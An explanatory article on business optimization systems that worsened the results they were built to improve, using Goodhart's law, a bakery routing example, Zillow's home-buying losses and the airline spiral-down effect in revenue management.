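# Business optimization systems that worsened the results they were built to improve

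## What does it mean for an optimizer to worsen its own target?

Companies and public agencies use software called optimizers to set prices, plan routes, schedule staff, order stock and place advertising. An optimizer chooses the actions that make a stated quantity, such as profit or mileage, as large or as small as possible. Some optimizers have worsened the result their owners wanted to improve. Zillow, a US property company, lost money on homes it chose to buy with the help of such software, and school buses in Louisville, Kentucky, ran late on optimized routes. From outside, such a failure looks much like bad luck or broken code, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how an optimizer works.

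### The parts of an optimizer

For example, a bakery might have one van that leaves at 6:00 with bread for a café, a hotel and a shop. The hotel needs its bread by 6:20 for breakfast, while the café and the shop can wait until 7:00. The owner buys route software to make the deliveries more punctual.

The software starts from data, here a log of past drives. From the log it computes a forecast of how long each road will take tomorrow: 10 minutes from bakery to café, 20 from bakery to hotel, 15 from bakery to shop, 12 from café to hotel, 10 from hotel to shop and 20 from café to shop. The objective is the quantity to minimize, in this case total driving minutes. The constraints are the conditions that every route must meet: visit each customer once and return to the bakery. The chosen action is the route that scores best. Three stops allow only six routes (ignoring the time for unloading):

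| Order of stops | Driving minutes | Bread at the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| café, hotel, shop | 47 | 6:22 |
| shop, hotel, café | 47 | 6:25 |
| hotel, shop, café | 60 | 6:20 |
| café, shop, hotel | 60 | 6:40 |
| hotel, café, shop | 67 | 6:20 |
| shop, café, hotel | 67 | 6:47 |

The software sends the van to the café, then the hotel, then the shop. The driver used to go to the hotel first, out of habit, and reached all three customers on time with 60 minutes of driving. The new route saves 13 minutes a day, but the hotel's bread arrives late, so only two of the three deliveries are on time. The software worked correctly and found the true minimum of its objective.

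The forecast can do damage too, though not in proportion to its error. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives an example with two routes, one of fixed cost and one whose cost varies with a feature such as the weather. A line that fits the cost data well puts the switch between the routes at a feature value of 4, when the right switching point is near 1. A line that fits worse puts the switch in about the right place and gives better decisions. Liu therefore judges a forecast by its decision loss:

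$\ell(\hat{c}, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat{c}) - c^\top w^*(c)$

Here $c$ is the list of true costs, $\hat{c}$ is the list of forecast costs, and $w^*$ is the action the optimizer picks for a given list. The loss is the true cost of the chosen action minus the true cost of the best action.

In the bakery example, a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision. If the forecast overstates the travel time on all six roads by half, the 47-minute route still scores best, so the decision loss is zero. If the forecast is instead exact on five roads but puts the café–hotel road at 26 minutes instead of 12, the best route scores 61. The software then switches to a 60-minute route, and the loss is 13 minutes. Yet the second forecast is more accurate by the usual measure, the sum of squared errors (196 against 342).

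### Target metric, objective and proxy

The bakery's owner wanted to improve punctuality, which is the target metric. The software's objective was to minimize driving minutes, subject to its constraints. Driving minutes had seemed a reasonable proxy, or measurable stand-in, for punctuality because shorter routes usually mean earlier arrivals. Advertisers also use clicks as a proxy for sales.

Goodhart's law describes what tends to happen next: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law this wording, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) note in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. "Target" here means the measure people steer by, which in the bakery would be driving minutes, not punctuality. The economist Charles Goodhart, working at the Bank of England around 1970, had estimated how the demand for money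 depends on other economic quantities. The Bank used the result as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, and within a couple of years the relationship broke down. Across developed countries, the definition of money that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls turning that observation into a jocular footnote for a 1975 conference.

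El-Mhamdi and Hoang give Goodhart's law a mathematical form. They write the measure as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy. As one selects for ever higher $M$, further selection stops helping the goal in the weak form of the law and harms it in the strong form. Which form applies depends mostly on the tail of $\xi$, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. If $\xi$ follows a normal distribution, the measure becomes less useful only very slowly. If huge discrepancies are common enough, a measure that correlates 0.9 with the goal may already be misleading when selecting more narrowly than the top half of the options, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. An optimizer that compares thousands of plans and keeps one selects far more narrowly than the top 1%.

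A proxy can lose its correlation with the goal without doing harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) describes a benign case, in which the correlation between measure and goal fades to zero among the top options while the goal keeps rising. It also constructs a case in which the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises, because large discrepancies between the two occur with low values of the goal. A weakening correlation is therefore only a warning, and one has to measure the goal itself to know whether it has worsened.

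*Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In the regressional case, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so the top scores are partly due to error. In the extremal case, hard optimization leads to unusual conditions where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In the causal case, the proxy and goal moved together but the proxy didn't cause the goal, so pushing on the proxy does nothing for the goal. In the adversarial case, other people exploit the measure for their own ends. A cautious trial may miss the extremal problem, because mild optimization may show no sign of it.

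### Which cases count

An optimizer has worsened its own target if it was in real use and not only in a simulation, its owner had stated a target metric, and that metric came out worse than it would have been without the system (the counterfactual).

The third condition is the hardest. The bakery meets it if the driver would have kept visiting the hotel first without the software. But if the driver was about to retire and the replacement would have started with the café, the software did not worsen punctuality, even though punctuality fell the day the bakery started using it.

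These conditions exclude some familiar complaints. Some systems hit their target but harm other people. El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite the recommendation systems of large internet platforms, which mostly maximize clicks, watch time and similar measures of engagement, and which critics hold responsible for promoting misinformation and polarization. If a company wanted engagement and engagement rose, the system worked for its owner. It would count only if the company had wanted satisfied users and lost them. Systems that fall short of a forecast do not count either. If a vendor promises to cut late deliveries by 20% and cuts them by 5%, the product was oversold, but it still improved deliveries.

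Plain software failures are another separate category. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, reports that Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost 465 million dollars in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. The case is little help in understanding optimization because the program, unlike the bakery's software, did something its makers had not intended.

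### Four causes

Objective misspecification means that the objective, its constraints or its fixed assumptions omit or misstate something the target metric depends on. For example, the bakery's software doesn't include the hotel's 6:20 deadline. Adding the deadline as a constraint fixes the problem, because the best route that meets it is the driver's old one.

Distribution shift means that conditions in use differ from those in the data or assumptions behind the system. The bakery's log comes from the school holidays, but the van now drives in term-time traffic. For systems that learn from data, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes distribution shift as a change in the data between training and deployment, and distinguishes changes in the inputs from changes in what the system has to learn about them. A change in the inputs is called covariate shift. *The Distribution Shift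 Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) illustrates it with a neural network that sets traffic lights based on the number of vehicles in each lane. When traffic volume changes, the lanes fill in patterns missing from the training data. In concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes, as when roadworks make the same number of cars take longer to clear.

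A large shift can be harmless. In Liu's two-route example, raising the cost of the variable route where it is already the worse choice is a big change by standard statistical measures, but the best decision stays the same. Likewise, a slower café–shop road would not affect the bakery's 47-minute route, because the van never takes that road.

A feedback loop exists when a system's decisions change the data or behaviour on which its later decisions rest. If the bakery has added the hotel's deadline, a week of roadworks might leave a time of 20 minutes in the log for the road between the hotel and the shop. The software then switches to a route that is normally seven minutes longer. The van never drives the original road again, so the log never shows that the roadworks have ended. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts such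 loops by what the decision alters: who turns up, what those people are like, what the system observes about them, which cases enter its training data, or the outcome itself. A hiring system that learns only about the people it hired has a loop through its training data. A lender who charges risky borrowers more interest, making them more likely to default, has a loop through the outcome.

Retraining on fresh data does not necessarily fix a feedback loop. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two conditions. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own use would produce. A system can settle on a stable model that is far from optimal, and every check against its own records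 will then indicate that no other model would do better. The bakery's detour has the same weakness, because the longer route is the best one based on the current log.

An input fault is wrong, missing or outdated data reaching a system whose logic may be sound, as when the bakery's customer file still holds the hotel's old address. Sculley and colleagues describe how such faults arise in larger systems. In one example, a company moves to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in the model as inputs. A year later someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and predictions for the products that depended on them go wrong. Correcting an input can also cause trouble. If a model has adapted to a badly calibrated input, an unannounced repair of that input will make its predictions less accurate.

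One event can have several of these causes. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a navigation system at the end of a concert. An accident partly blocks the main road and a small country road looks faster, so the system recommends it to everyone, and the small road jams. The recommendations change the traffic that the next forecast is based on, which is a feedback loop. Traffic on the small road no longer resembles the data from ordinary evenings, which is distribution shift. The system also assumes that its advice doesn't affect travel times, which is objective misspecification. If news of the accident reached the system ten minutes late, there would be an input fault too. This can happen without any driver gaming the system, which is why Kehrenberg and colleagues resist equating such effects with Goodhart's law.

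*Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that an owner who overlooks the effect of a system's own predictions will see what looks like distribution shift, and that the usual response is to retrain more often. This response suits changes that come from outside the system, but when the system causes the change, each new version may cause another.

### Weighing the evidence

The strongest evidence that an optimizer did harm comes from a randomized experiment, in which chance decides which shops, routes or customers get the system and the others show what would have happened without it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, in *Management Science*, summarizes several field experiments. Krakowski and colleagues, working with the sales force of a multinational pharmaceutical firm, found that AI assistance could leave performance below the baseline when the firm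 had not tailored it to the way its salespeople think. Kesavan and colleagues let people adjust the forecasts that fed a stock-ordering algorithm at a US car parts chain, and profit rose by 4.92% on average. They measured profit because forecast accuracy alone would not have shown whether the change helped. Experiments can also understate harm. If only half the drivers at the concert had received the navigation advice, the other half would still have sat in some of the same jams, so the difference between the two groups would have been smaller than the harm.

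Independent audits rank next. Auditors can read internal records and have less reason to protect anyone, but they usually arrive afterwards and have to estimate what would have happened without the system. Company filings rank below audits. A listed company faces legal penalties for misstating its losses, so the amounts deserve trust, but the explanation comes from the managers who incurred the losses. Testimony by interested parties, such as the vendor, the staff or the official who signed the contract, ranks lower still. It is often the only account of what happened inside, but each witness has a motive to place the blame elsewhere. Press reports rank last because they mostly relay the other kinds of evidence, and a report that quotes an audit is worth about as much as the audit. This ranking applies to whether the system caused the harm. For explaining how it did so, an engineer's testimony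 may well be more useful than an experiment that yields a single number.

Much of the non-experimental evidence compares results before and after a system was installed, which can make the system look worse or better than it was. Suppose the bakery has grown to two depots and installs its software at the northern one on 1 December. Punctuality there falls from 95% in November to 85% in December. At the southern depot, which still plans by hand, it falls from 94% to 80%, because December brings snow and Christmas orders. If the northern depot would otherwise have dropped by the same 14 points, it would have ended at 81%, so the software raised its punctuality by four points, even though the before-and-after comparison shows a fall of ten. If the bakery installed the software in spring instead, a general improvement in the roads could hide real harm.

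The southern depot is a fair comparison only if results at both depots would have changed in the same way without the software. That is more plausible when the trial depot is chosen at random, but managers tend to choose the one that is struggling. They also tend to buy software after an unusually bad period. Such periods often end on their own, so results may improve after the purchase even if the software is slowing the recovery.

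## Why did Zillow lose money on the homes it chose to buy?

Zillow became known for the Zestimate, a free online estimate of a home's value, launched in 2006. In 2018 it began buying homes through a new service, Zillow Offers, which paid owners in cash, renovated the homes and listed them for sale. The industry calls such companies iBuyers, short for "instant buyers", and Zillow's main rival was Opendoor. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the service, and that year it wrote down the value of its homes by about $408 million.

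### From offer to resale

An owner who wanted to sell asked Zillow for an offer. An algorithm estimated the price and specialist analysts added their judgement, according to the investors' complaint that the court summarizes in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. If the owner accepted, Zillow bought the home, hired contractors to repair it and listed it for sale. Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, lists the costs along the way. Zillow paid for the repairs, then for utilities, taxes and maintenance while the home stood empty, and finally for agents' commissions, title fees and staging. It also paid interest on the money it had borrowed. To break even, it therefore needed

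$\text{offer} \le \hat{P} - R - H - S$

where $\hat{P}$ is the forecast resale price, $R$ the cost of repairs, $H$ the cost of holding the home (interest included) and $S$ the cost of selling it.

The resale price was the hardest thing to forecast because the sale was months away. On Zillow's November 2021 earnings call, its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the business had depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead. Zillow had publicly set a target of staying within two percentage points of break-even on the homes it sold. It also had to forecast holding costs, which rose with each month a house sat empty.

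iBuyers such as Zillow had little margin for error. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) covers Zillow, Opendoor and a smaller rival, Offerpad, among other iBuyers, in five American markets between 2013 and 2018. These companies paid 3.6% less than other buyers for comparable homes, or about $9,000 less on an average sale. They resold the homes for about 5% more than they had paid, and also charged the seller a fee. Tomasz Piskorski, who co-wrote the paper, warned in The Real Deal's *Can iBuying go the distance?* that a 5% fall in house prices would reduce this thin margin.

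### The third quarter of 2021

Between July and September 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to company figures reported by Michigan Public (2021). At that rate, Zillow would have needed more than nine months to sell the homes it bought in that quarter, well beyond the period its forecasts were meant to cover.

On 17 October 2021, Bloomberg reported that Zillow had stopped making new offers on homes for the rest of the year. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) recounts that the company blamed a labour shortage, but two weeks later was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion. The next day, Zillow announced in its November 2021 results release that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its stock of homes by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to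 $265 million, mainly on homes it had yet to take over.

A write-down depends on a forecast of the resale price. At the end of each quarter, the company compares what a home has cost so far with what it will probably sell for, minus selling costs, and records any shortfall immediately. Zillow had overestimated resale prices in the summer, but in November it underestimated them, so its forecast of further losses was too high. Its February 2022 shareholder letter reported fourth-quarter write-downs of only $93 million, because homes had sold for more than it expected.

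Zillow still lost an average of $24,738 per home, before interest, on the 8,353 homes it sold in the fourth quarter for about $400,000 each. Selling costs made up about $12,600 of that loss and holding costs about $3,000. The remaining $9,100 or so was lost because the homes resold for less than Zillow had spent to buy and repair them. After interest, the average loss was $27,609. A year earlier, Zillow had made an average profit of $19,206 by the same measure on 923 homes.

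The division that contained Zillow Offers lost $881 million before tax in 2021. That figure includes the write-downs, overheads and about $71 million of restructuring costs. According to Zillow's *4Q22 Shareholders' Letter* (2023), the company started 2022 with 10,000 homes and ended it with none. Its discontinued operations, where it had planned to report Zillow Offers, lost only about $13 million that year.

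The harm is unusually clear here because Zillow would have had more money if it had not bought the homes it sold at a loss. It is much harder to say why it paid too much for them.

### The optimizer's curse

A buyer can overpay even if its estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, proved this for any procedure that estimates the value of several options and takes the one that looks best. Suppose option $i$ has the true value $\mu_i$ and the estimate $V_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the error $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. Let $k$ be the option with the highest estimate and $b$ the option that is truly best. Then $V_k \ge V_b$, because $k$ has the highest estimate, and $\mu_k \le \mu_b$, because nothing is worth more than $b$. Subtracting one from the other gives

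$V_k - \mu_k \ge V_b - \mu_b = \varepsilon_b$

The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or more. On average, the chosen option is therefore worth less than its estimate, unless the errors never affect the choice. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest one favours options whose estimates happen to be too high, which is the regressional case of Goodhart's law.

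EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example from Smith and Winkler in which three options each have a true value of zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a buyer who picks that option can expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart, because errors then change the choice less often. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrected some figures for this effect, but the pattern held. Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment as a remedy. In a simple case, this means moving each estimate towards the average for similar options, and moving it further when the estimate is noisier.

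### When the seller knows more than the buyer

Zillow faced a stronger version of the curse because the owners decided whether to accept its offers. An owner knows about problems such as a damp basement or noise from next door, and can ask a local agent for a second opinion. This is adverse selection, in which the better-informed side accepts mostly the deals that are bad for the other side.

Suppose every home is truly worth $300,000 and the company's estimates are unbiased, with normally distributed errors and a standard error of 5%, or $15,000. The company offers what it thinks the home is worth, and owners accept only offers above the true value. The company then never buys a home it has undervalued. It buys the other half, and its average overpayment in dollars is

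$E[\varepsilon \mid \varepsilon > 0] = \sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8 \times 15{,}000 \approx 12{,}000$

A standard error of 5% is plausible for this business. In its annual report, Zillow gives the Zestimate's median error as 2.65% for homes listed for sale and 7.26% for homes off the market. If the errors are normally distributed, these figures correspond to standard errors of about 4% and 11%. The analysts probably made the actual offers somewhat more accurate than the Zestimate alone.

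Bidding lower helps less than one might expect. The table keeps the $300,000 homes and varies what the company offers and what owners will take:

| Company's offer | Lowest price owners accept | Share who accept | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| its estimate | $300,000 | 50% | $12,000 above true value |
| its estimate less $10,800 | $300,000 | 24% | $8,800 above true value |
| its estimate less $10,800 | $285,000 | 61% | $1,400 below true value |
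| its estimate plus $10,200 | $285,000 | 95% | $11,700 above true value |

The $10,800 deduction is the 3.6% discount that Buchak and colleagues measured. If owners insist on full value, the discount halves the number of purchases, but the company still overpays for every home it buys. It makes money only if owners are in enough of a hurry to accept less, such as $285,000 for a quick sale. Even then, it keeps only $1,400 of the intended $10,800 and loses the rest to adverse selection.

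Buchak and colleagues found that basic facts such as size, age and location explained over 80% of the variation in prices in sales involving an iBuyer, compared with 68% in other sales. Other buyers presumably also paid for things an algorithm misses, such as a view or a well-kept park. The iBuyers bought nothing in the quarter of the market where homes were hardest to price. Among the homes they did buy, they earned the lowest returns on those that were harder to price.

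They also fitted a mathematical model of the housing market to those records. In the model, adverse selection gets worse when homes sell fast. A listed home normally took about 90 days to sell, so owners would accept a discount to sell to an iBuyer in 15 days. When the model's typical selling time falls to 30 days, owners of good homes stop accepting the discount, and about 80% of the homes the iBuyer judges to be in good condition turn out not to be. In the table, this corresponds to owners raising the lowest price they will accept from $285,000 towards $300,000. Homes were selling this fast in much of the US in the summer of 2021. In June, the typical listing had a buyer within 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year before.

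But the evidence of adverse selection at Zillow is indirect. The sales records end in 2018, and Buchak and colleagues explain Zillow's exit with their model, not with data on Zillow's transactions. Barton said that only about 10% of serious sellers accepted an offer, which fits strong selection, but low bids alone would produce the same rate. Adverse selection was presumably also present in late 2020, when Zillow was making $19,206 a home, so it can explain the collapse only if it became much worse during 2021 or if rising prices had been hiding it.

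### The turn in price growth

Unlike an error about one home, an error about the whole market does not average out over thousands of purchases. It can cause a company to overpay even when prices are rising. If the company expects prices to rise by 6% before it resells and they rise by only 2%, it overpays by about $12,000 on every $300,000 home.

On the Zillow call, the finance chief, Allen Parker, said that early in 2021 the forecasts had failed to keep up with rapidly rising prices. In the second half of the year prices kept rising, but much more slowly, and Zillow had agreed to pay more for homes than it could expect to get back. It went from a 5.76% profit on homes sold in the second quarter to an expected loss of 5% to 7% in the fourth. Barton said that the company had tested its plans on historical data and in simulations, but that price swings this large were beyond anything it had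 modelled as possible, which would make this a case of distribution shift.

The market turn hurt other companies too. According to a summary of Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*, the median markup across all iBuyers fell from 6.7% to 1.8% in one quarter, and in several metropolitan areas the typical home resold at a loss. Zillow's poor sales pulled that median down, but Opendoor sold almost twice as many homes as Zillow that quarter.

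Opendoor is the best available comparison. In the same quarter, it sold 5,988 homes and had a net loss of $57 million (RealTrends, 2021). Zillow's home-buying division lost $422 million before tax on about half as many sales, mostly through write-downs on homes it still held. The difference suggests that the market alone did not cause Zillow's loss. The comparison is rough because the two companies may have bought in different cities and at different times, and Zillow was valuing homes that it was about to sell off in a hurry.

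Opendoor had also lost money in every quarter since it went public in late 2020, including $421 million in the first nine months of 2021, but it kept buying homes after Zillow stopped. By early 2023, Zillow was letting sellers in Atlanta and Raleigh request a cash offer from Opendoor through Zillow's website. Opendoor carried the risk of owning the homes.

Buchak and colleagues suggest that Zillow's rivals saw the danger and bought fewer homes in late 2021, but the rivals' purchases rose in the third quarter. *iBuyer Market Share Rockets to New High* (2021) reports that iBuyers bought around 28,000 homes that quarter, up from 15,000 in the second. Zillow bought 9,680 of them, so its rivals bought about 18,000, more than the whole industry had bought in the previous quarter. Any cutback must have come in the autumn, when the slowdown was easier to see.

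### The decision to buy more

Zillow also chose to buy faster. Barton told investors that home-buying would become consistently profitable only at a large scale, and the company had a target of 5,000 purchases a month. Zillow thus used the number of homes it bought as a proxy for later profit. By early 2021 it was behind its competitors.

Investors suing Zillow over its statements that summer say it then launched "Project Ketchup", a programme to catch up. By their account, which the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarizes, managers added as much as 7% to the algorithm's price, and purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow credited the growth to better pricing models and strong demand. The investors also say Zillow ordered smaller renovation jobs and paid contractors less for them, so many contractors cut back or refused new work. Unrepaired homes piled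 up, which raised holding costs and left Zillow more exposed when the market slowed.

These are allegations. The trial court allowed the investors to sue as a group, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2025), but neither ruling decides whether their account is true. Zillow has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision on the group claim. Its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes the manual adjustments as a way to make the pricing algorithm more accurate.

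Some of the explanation does not depend on the lawsuit. Parker told investors that Zillow had decided to speed up its purchases after a good first quarter. He also said that it had overestimated how quickly it could expand its operations, and that renovation labour was short across the industry. Third-quarter revenue from homes was $1.2 billion instead of the expected $1.45 billion, mainly because Zillow could not renovate and resell homes fast enough.

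The two descriptions of the price increases may both be right. If the algorithm lagged behind a fast-rising market, its prices were too low, and raising them made the offers more accurate. The same increase would also win more homes. Once price growth slowed, the correction was no longer necessary, and keeping it would have meant overpaying. In the table, adding 7% ($21,000) to the discounted offers raises acceptance from 61% to 95% and turns a gain of $1,400 a home into a loss of $11,700. Because nearly every owner accepts, adverse selection has almost vanished, and the company loses money because it pays too much for good and bad homes alike.

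### What the public record cannot settle

The size of the loss does not show what caused it, because under ordinary assumptions adverse selection, a slowdown in price growth and a deliberate increase in offers would each cost about $12,000 on a $300,000 home. The most likely explanation is a combination of the three. The slowdown hurt every iBuyer, but it hurt Zillow more because Zillow had just bought a large number of homes that it could not repair and resell quickly. Adverse selection probably added to the loss, but it has the least direct evidence in Zillow's case.

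Separating the causes would require the algorithm's price for each home, any change people made to it, the final offer, the owner's answer and the eventual sale price. Homes whose owners refused Zillow's offer would be especially informative. If the algorithm had overvalued only the homes Zillow bought, the cause would be adverse selection, whereas misjudging the market would have inflated its prices for both groups equally. Acceptance rates by quarter would also help, because higher offers raise them and a fast-selling market lowers them, but Barton gave only the overall rate of about 10%.

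How much the software is to blame depends on why Zillow overpaid. If the software set prices too high, it failed, either because it didn't account for owners being more likely to accept offers that were too high or because it was trained on data from calmer markets. If managers raised sound prices to reach a purchase target, Zillow would have lost less money by leaving the software's prices unchanged.

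The iBuyers may also have affected the prices they were predicting. They accounted for 10.8% of home purchases in Phoenix that quarter, and Buchak and colleagues found that when iBuyers entered a market, prices rose even in sales between other parties. An algorithm that learns from recent sales would treat such a rise like one caused by ordinary demand. It is unknown how much this affected Zillow's forecasts.

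Barton told analysts that Zillow could have fixed its forecasting in most markets. He closed the home-buying business because he would not accept the amount of capital at risk if the company made a similar mistake at ten or twenty times the size.

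## How can a system learn from its own sales data to earn less?

Zillow's purchases may have affected the house prices it was trying to predict. An airline's seat-control system has far more influence over its own data. It controls which fares are open on each flight, then forecasts demand from the tickets people bought. If passengers who would have paid more keep buying cheap seats, the forecast of high-fare demand falls, the system opens more cheap seats, and revenue drops from one flight to the next. Researchers call this the spiral-down effect.

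### Littlewood's rule

In the early 1970s the British airline BOAC began offering lower fares to passengers who booked at least 21 days ahead. The discount could fill seats that would otherwise fly empty. But if BOAC sold too many cheap seats, it would have to turn away late bookers willing to pay the full fare. *Revenue Management*, a 1999 survey of the field by McGill and van Ryzin, traces modern seat control to a rule that Littlewood, of BOAC, proposed in 1972 for deciding how many seats to sell at the discount.

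Suppose the airline protects $L$ seats, meaning that it refuses to sell them at the low fare $f_2$ and keeps them for passengers paying the high fare $f_1$. The last protected seat earns $f_1$ only if at least $L$ high-fare passengers turn up. Selling it cheaply earns $f_2$ for certain. The airline should therefore go on protecting seats until the two are worth the same:

$f_1 \cdot P(D \ge L) = f_2, \quad \text{or} \quad P(D \ge L) = f_2 / f_1$

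Here $D$ is the number of passengers who want the high fare. With fares of $200 and $400, the airline protects seats until the chance of selling the last protected seat at the high fare is 50%. If high-fare demand is as likely to be above 60 as below it, the airline protects about 60 seats. If the low fare were $280, the airline would stop at a 70% chance and protect fewer seats. Airlines with many fares use an extension called EMSRb ("expected marginal seat revenue"), which compares each fare with an average of the fares above it.

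The rule assumes that low-fare passengers book first and that each passenger wants only one of the two fares. Airlines made this roughly true by attaching restrictions to cheap tickets. *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005) describes American Airlines' early discount fares, which were nonrefundable, had to be bought 30 days ahead and required a stay of at least seven days. Few business travellers could accept those terms. American estimated that seat control and related methods brought in an extra $1.4 billion over three years from about 1988, and others reported similar gains.

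### How the spiral works

Now suppose competition forces an airline to drop its restrictions. A flight has 100 seats, with fares of $200 and $400, and 100 travellers try to book in no particular order. Sixty would pay $400 but take the $200 fare if it is open. The other 40 will pay only $200.

If the airline protects $L$ seats, the first $100 - L$ travellers buy all the low-fare seats. Of the $L$ travellers who come later, 60% pay the high fare and the rest go away. High-fare sales are therefore $0.6L$, and revenue in dollars is

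$200(100 - L) + 400 \times 0.6L = 20{,}000 + 40L$

The system treats high-fare sales as high-fare demand and protects that number of seats on the next flight. The figures below are averages, so they include fractions of a passenger:

| Flight | Seats protected | Low-fare sales | High-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 36 | $22,400 |
| 2 | 36 | 64 | 21.6 | $21,440 |
| 3 | 21.6 | 78.4 | 13 | $20,864 |
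| 4 | 13 | 87 | 7.8 | $20,518 |
| eventually | 0 | 100 | 0 | $20,000 |
| low fare closed | 100 | 0 | 60 | $24,000 |

The forecast becomes more accurate as revenue falls. For the first flight, the system forecasts 60 high-fare sales and the airline makes 36, an error of 24. By the third flight the error is under nine, and eventually the system correctly predicts that nobody will pay $400. A manager who checked only forecast accuracy would conclude that the system was improving.

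The software causes only part of the loss. Under the old restrictions, the 60 travellers would have paid $400 each and the other 40 $200 each, or $32,000 in total. Without restrictions, even the best policy earns only $24,000. Dropping the restrictions therefore costs $8,000 a flight whatever software the airline uses, and the spiral can cost up to $4,000 more.

The same faulty learning can lower protection and still lead the airline to the best policy by accident. If only 40 of the 100 travellers would pay $400, closing the low fare would earn $16,000 and leaving it open would earn $20,000. In this example, closing the low fare earns more only if the share of travellers willing to pay the high fare exceeds the ratio of the low fare to the high one.

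### What the theorems cover

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) gives conditions under which the spiral occurs. In its model, an airline runs the same flight repeatedly, uses Littlewood's rule to decide how many seats to reserve for high-fare customers, and updates its forecast after each departure. The forecasting method would settle on the right answer if the pattern of observations settled down. But the airline mistakenly treats high-fare demand as fixed, when it depends on how many low-fare seats are open.

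Eijken (2009) restates the main results in *The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, a thesis at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. In the simplest case, the same number of travellers want each flight, all of them would pay the high fare if necessary, and the airline forecasts from its full record of past flights. If there are fewer travellers than seats, protection never rises and reaches zero after a finite number of flights. If the two numbers are equal, protection does not change. If there are more travellers than seats, and the airline also counts those it turns away, protection rises until everyone pays the high fare.

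Eijken works through an example of a flight with 60 seats, 50 travellers and fares of $400 and $100. The airline starts with the best policy and earns $20,000. Revenue drops to $17,000 on the second flight, $14,000 on the fifth and $11,000 on the seventeenth, and reaches its minimum of $5,000 by flight 257. Each step takes about four times as long as the one before, because the forecast still includes the older, better flights. If the flight runs once a week, the decline takes nearly five years, and managers could easily mistake it for a weakening market.

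Cooper and colleagues also show that the ratio of the low fare to the high fare can determine whether protection levels spiral down or up. They consider an airline whose observed high-fare demand equals its current protection level on average. If the airline forecasts with a normal distribution, protection spirals down when the low fare is more than half the high fare, and up when it is less than half. With an exponential distribution, the dividing line is $1/e$, or about 37%, of the high fare. Above these thresholds, Littlewood's rule protects fewer seats than the average of past observations, which then lowers the high-fare demand the airline observes next.

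The rule works as intended if the two groups of passengers are separate, the low-fare group books first, and the airline observes all high-fare demand. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) make this point in a short conference version of the work and simulate a case where these conditions fail. A plane has 100 seats, with fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 travellers arrive who want only the low fare, then 50 who would take either, then 50 who want only the high fare. The best policy protects 95 seats. An airline that used its mistaken model once and never updated it would protect 70.

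When the simulated airline updated its forecasts from high-fare sales, the number of seats it protected for high-fare customers fell towards zero in all ten runs, over about 2,000 flights. Early travellers filled the plane at the low fare, and most of those who wanted only the high fare found no seats. With these numbers, the best policy earns about 96 per flight, the mistaken model without updates about 91, and the mistaken model with updates about 70, so most of the loss came from the updating. A replay of old bookings would not have shown this loss, because the airline's decisions in a replay cannot change the next flight's data.

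Eijken's own simulations gave a smaller loss. With 100 seats and an average of 100 travellers, half of them flexible, the most reactive of three forecasting methods lost 7% of revenue in fewer than five flights. When Eijken widened the gap between the fares, two of the methods began to protect more seats instead of fewer, but the third still spiralled down.

### What airlines saw when the restrictions went

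From about 2002, many established airlines began to copy the simple tickets that low-cost airlines sold. In *Statistical Methods for Forecasting and Estimating Passenger Willingness-to-Pay in Airline Revenue Management*, Boyer (2010) lists the weakening restrictions: Saturday-night stay and advance-purchase requirements, non-refundable tickets and cancellation fees.

The biggest change in the US came in January 2005, when Delta introduced its SimpliFares. It cut its most expensive last-minute fares by up to half, capped one-way economy fares at $499 and abolished the Saturday-night rule. According to Aviation Strategy's *SimpliFares* (2005), earlier experiments of this kind by large established airlines had all lost revenue. The airlines carried more passengers, but not enough to make up for the lower revenue from each one. An analyst at Merrill Lynch expected the new fares to cost the industry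 $2 billion to $3 billion in 2005, or 3–4% of its revenue.

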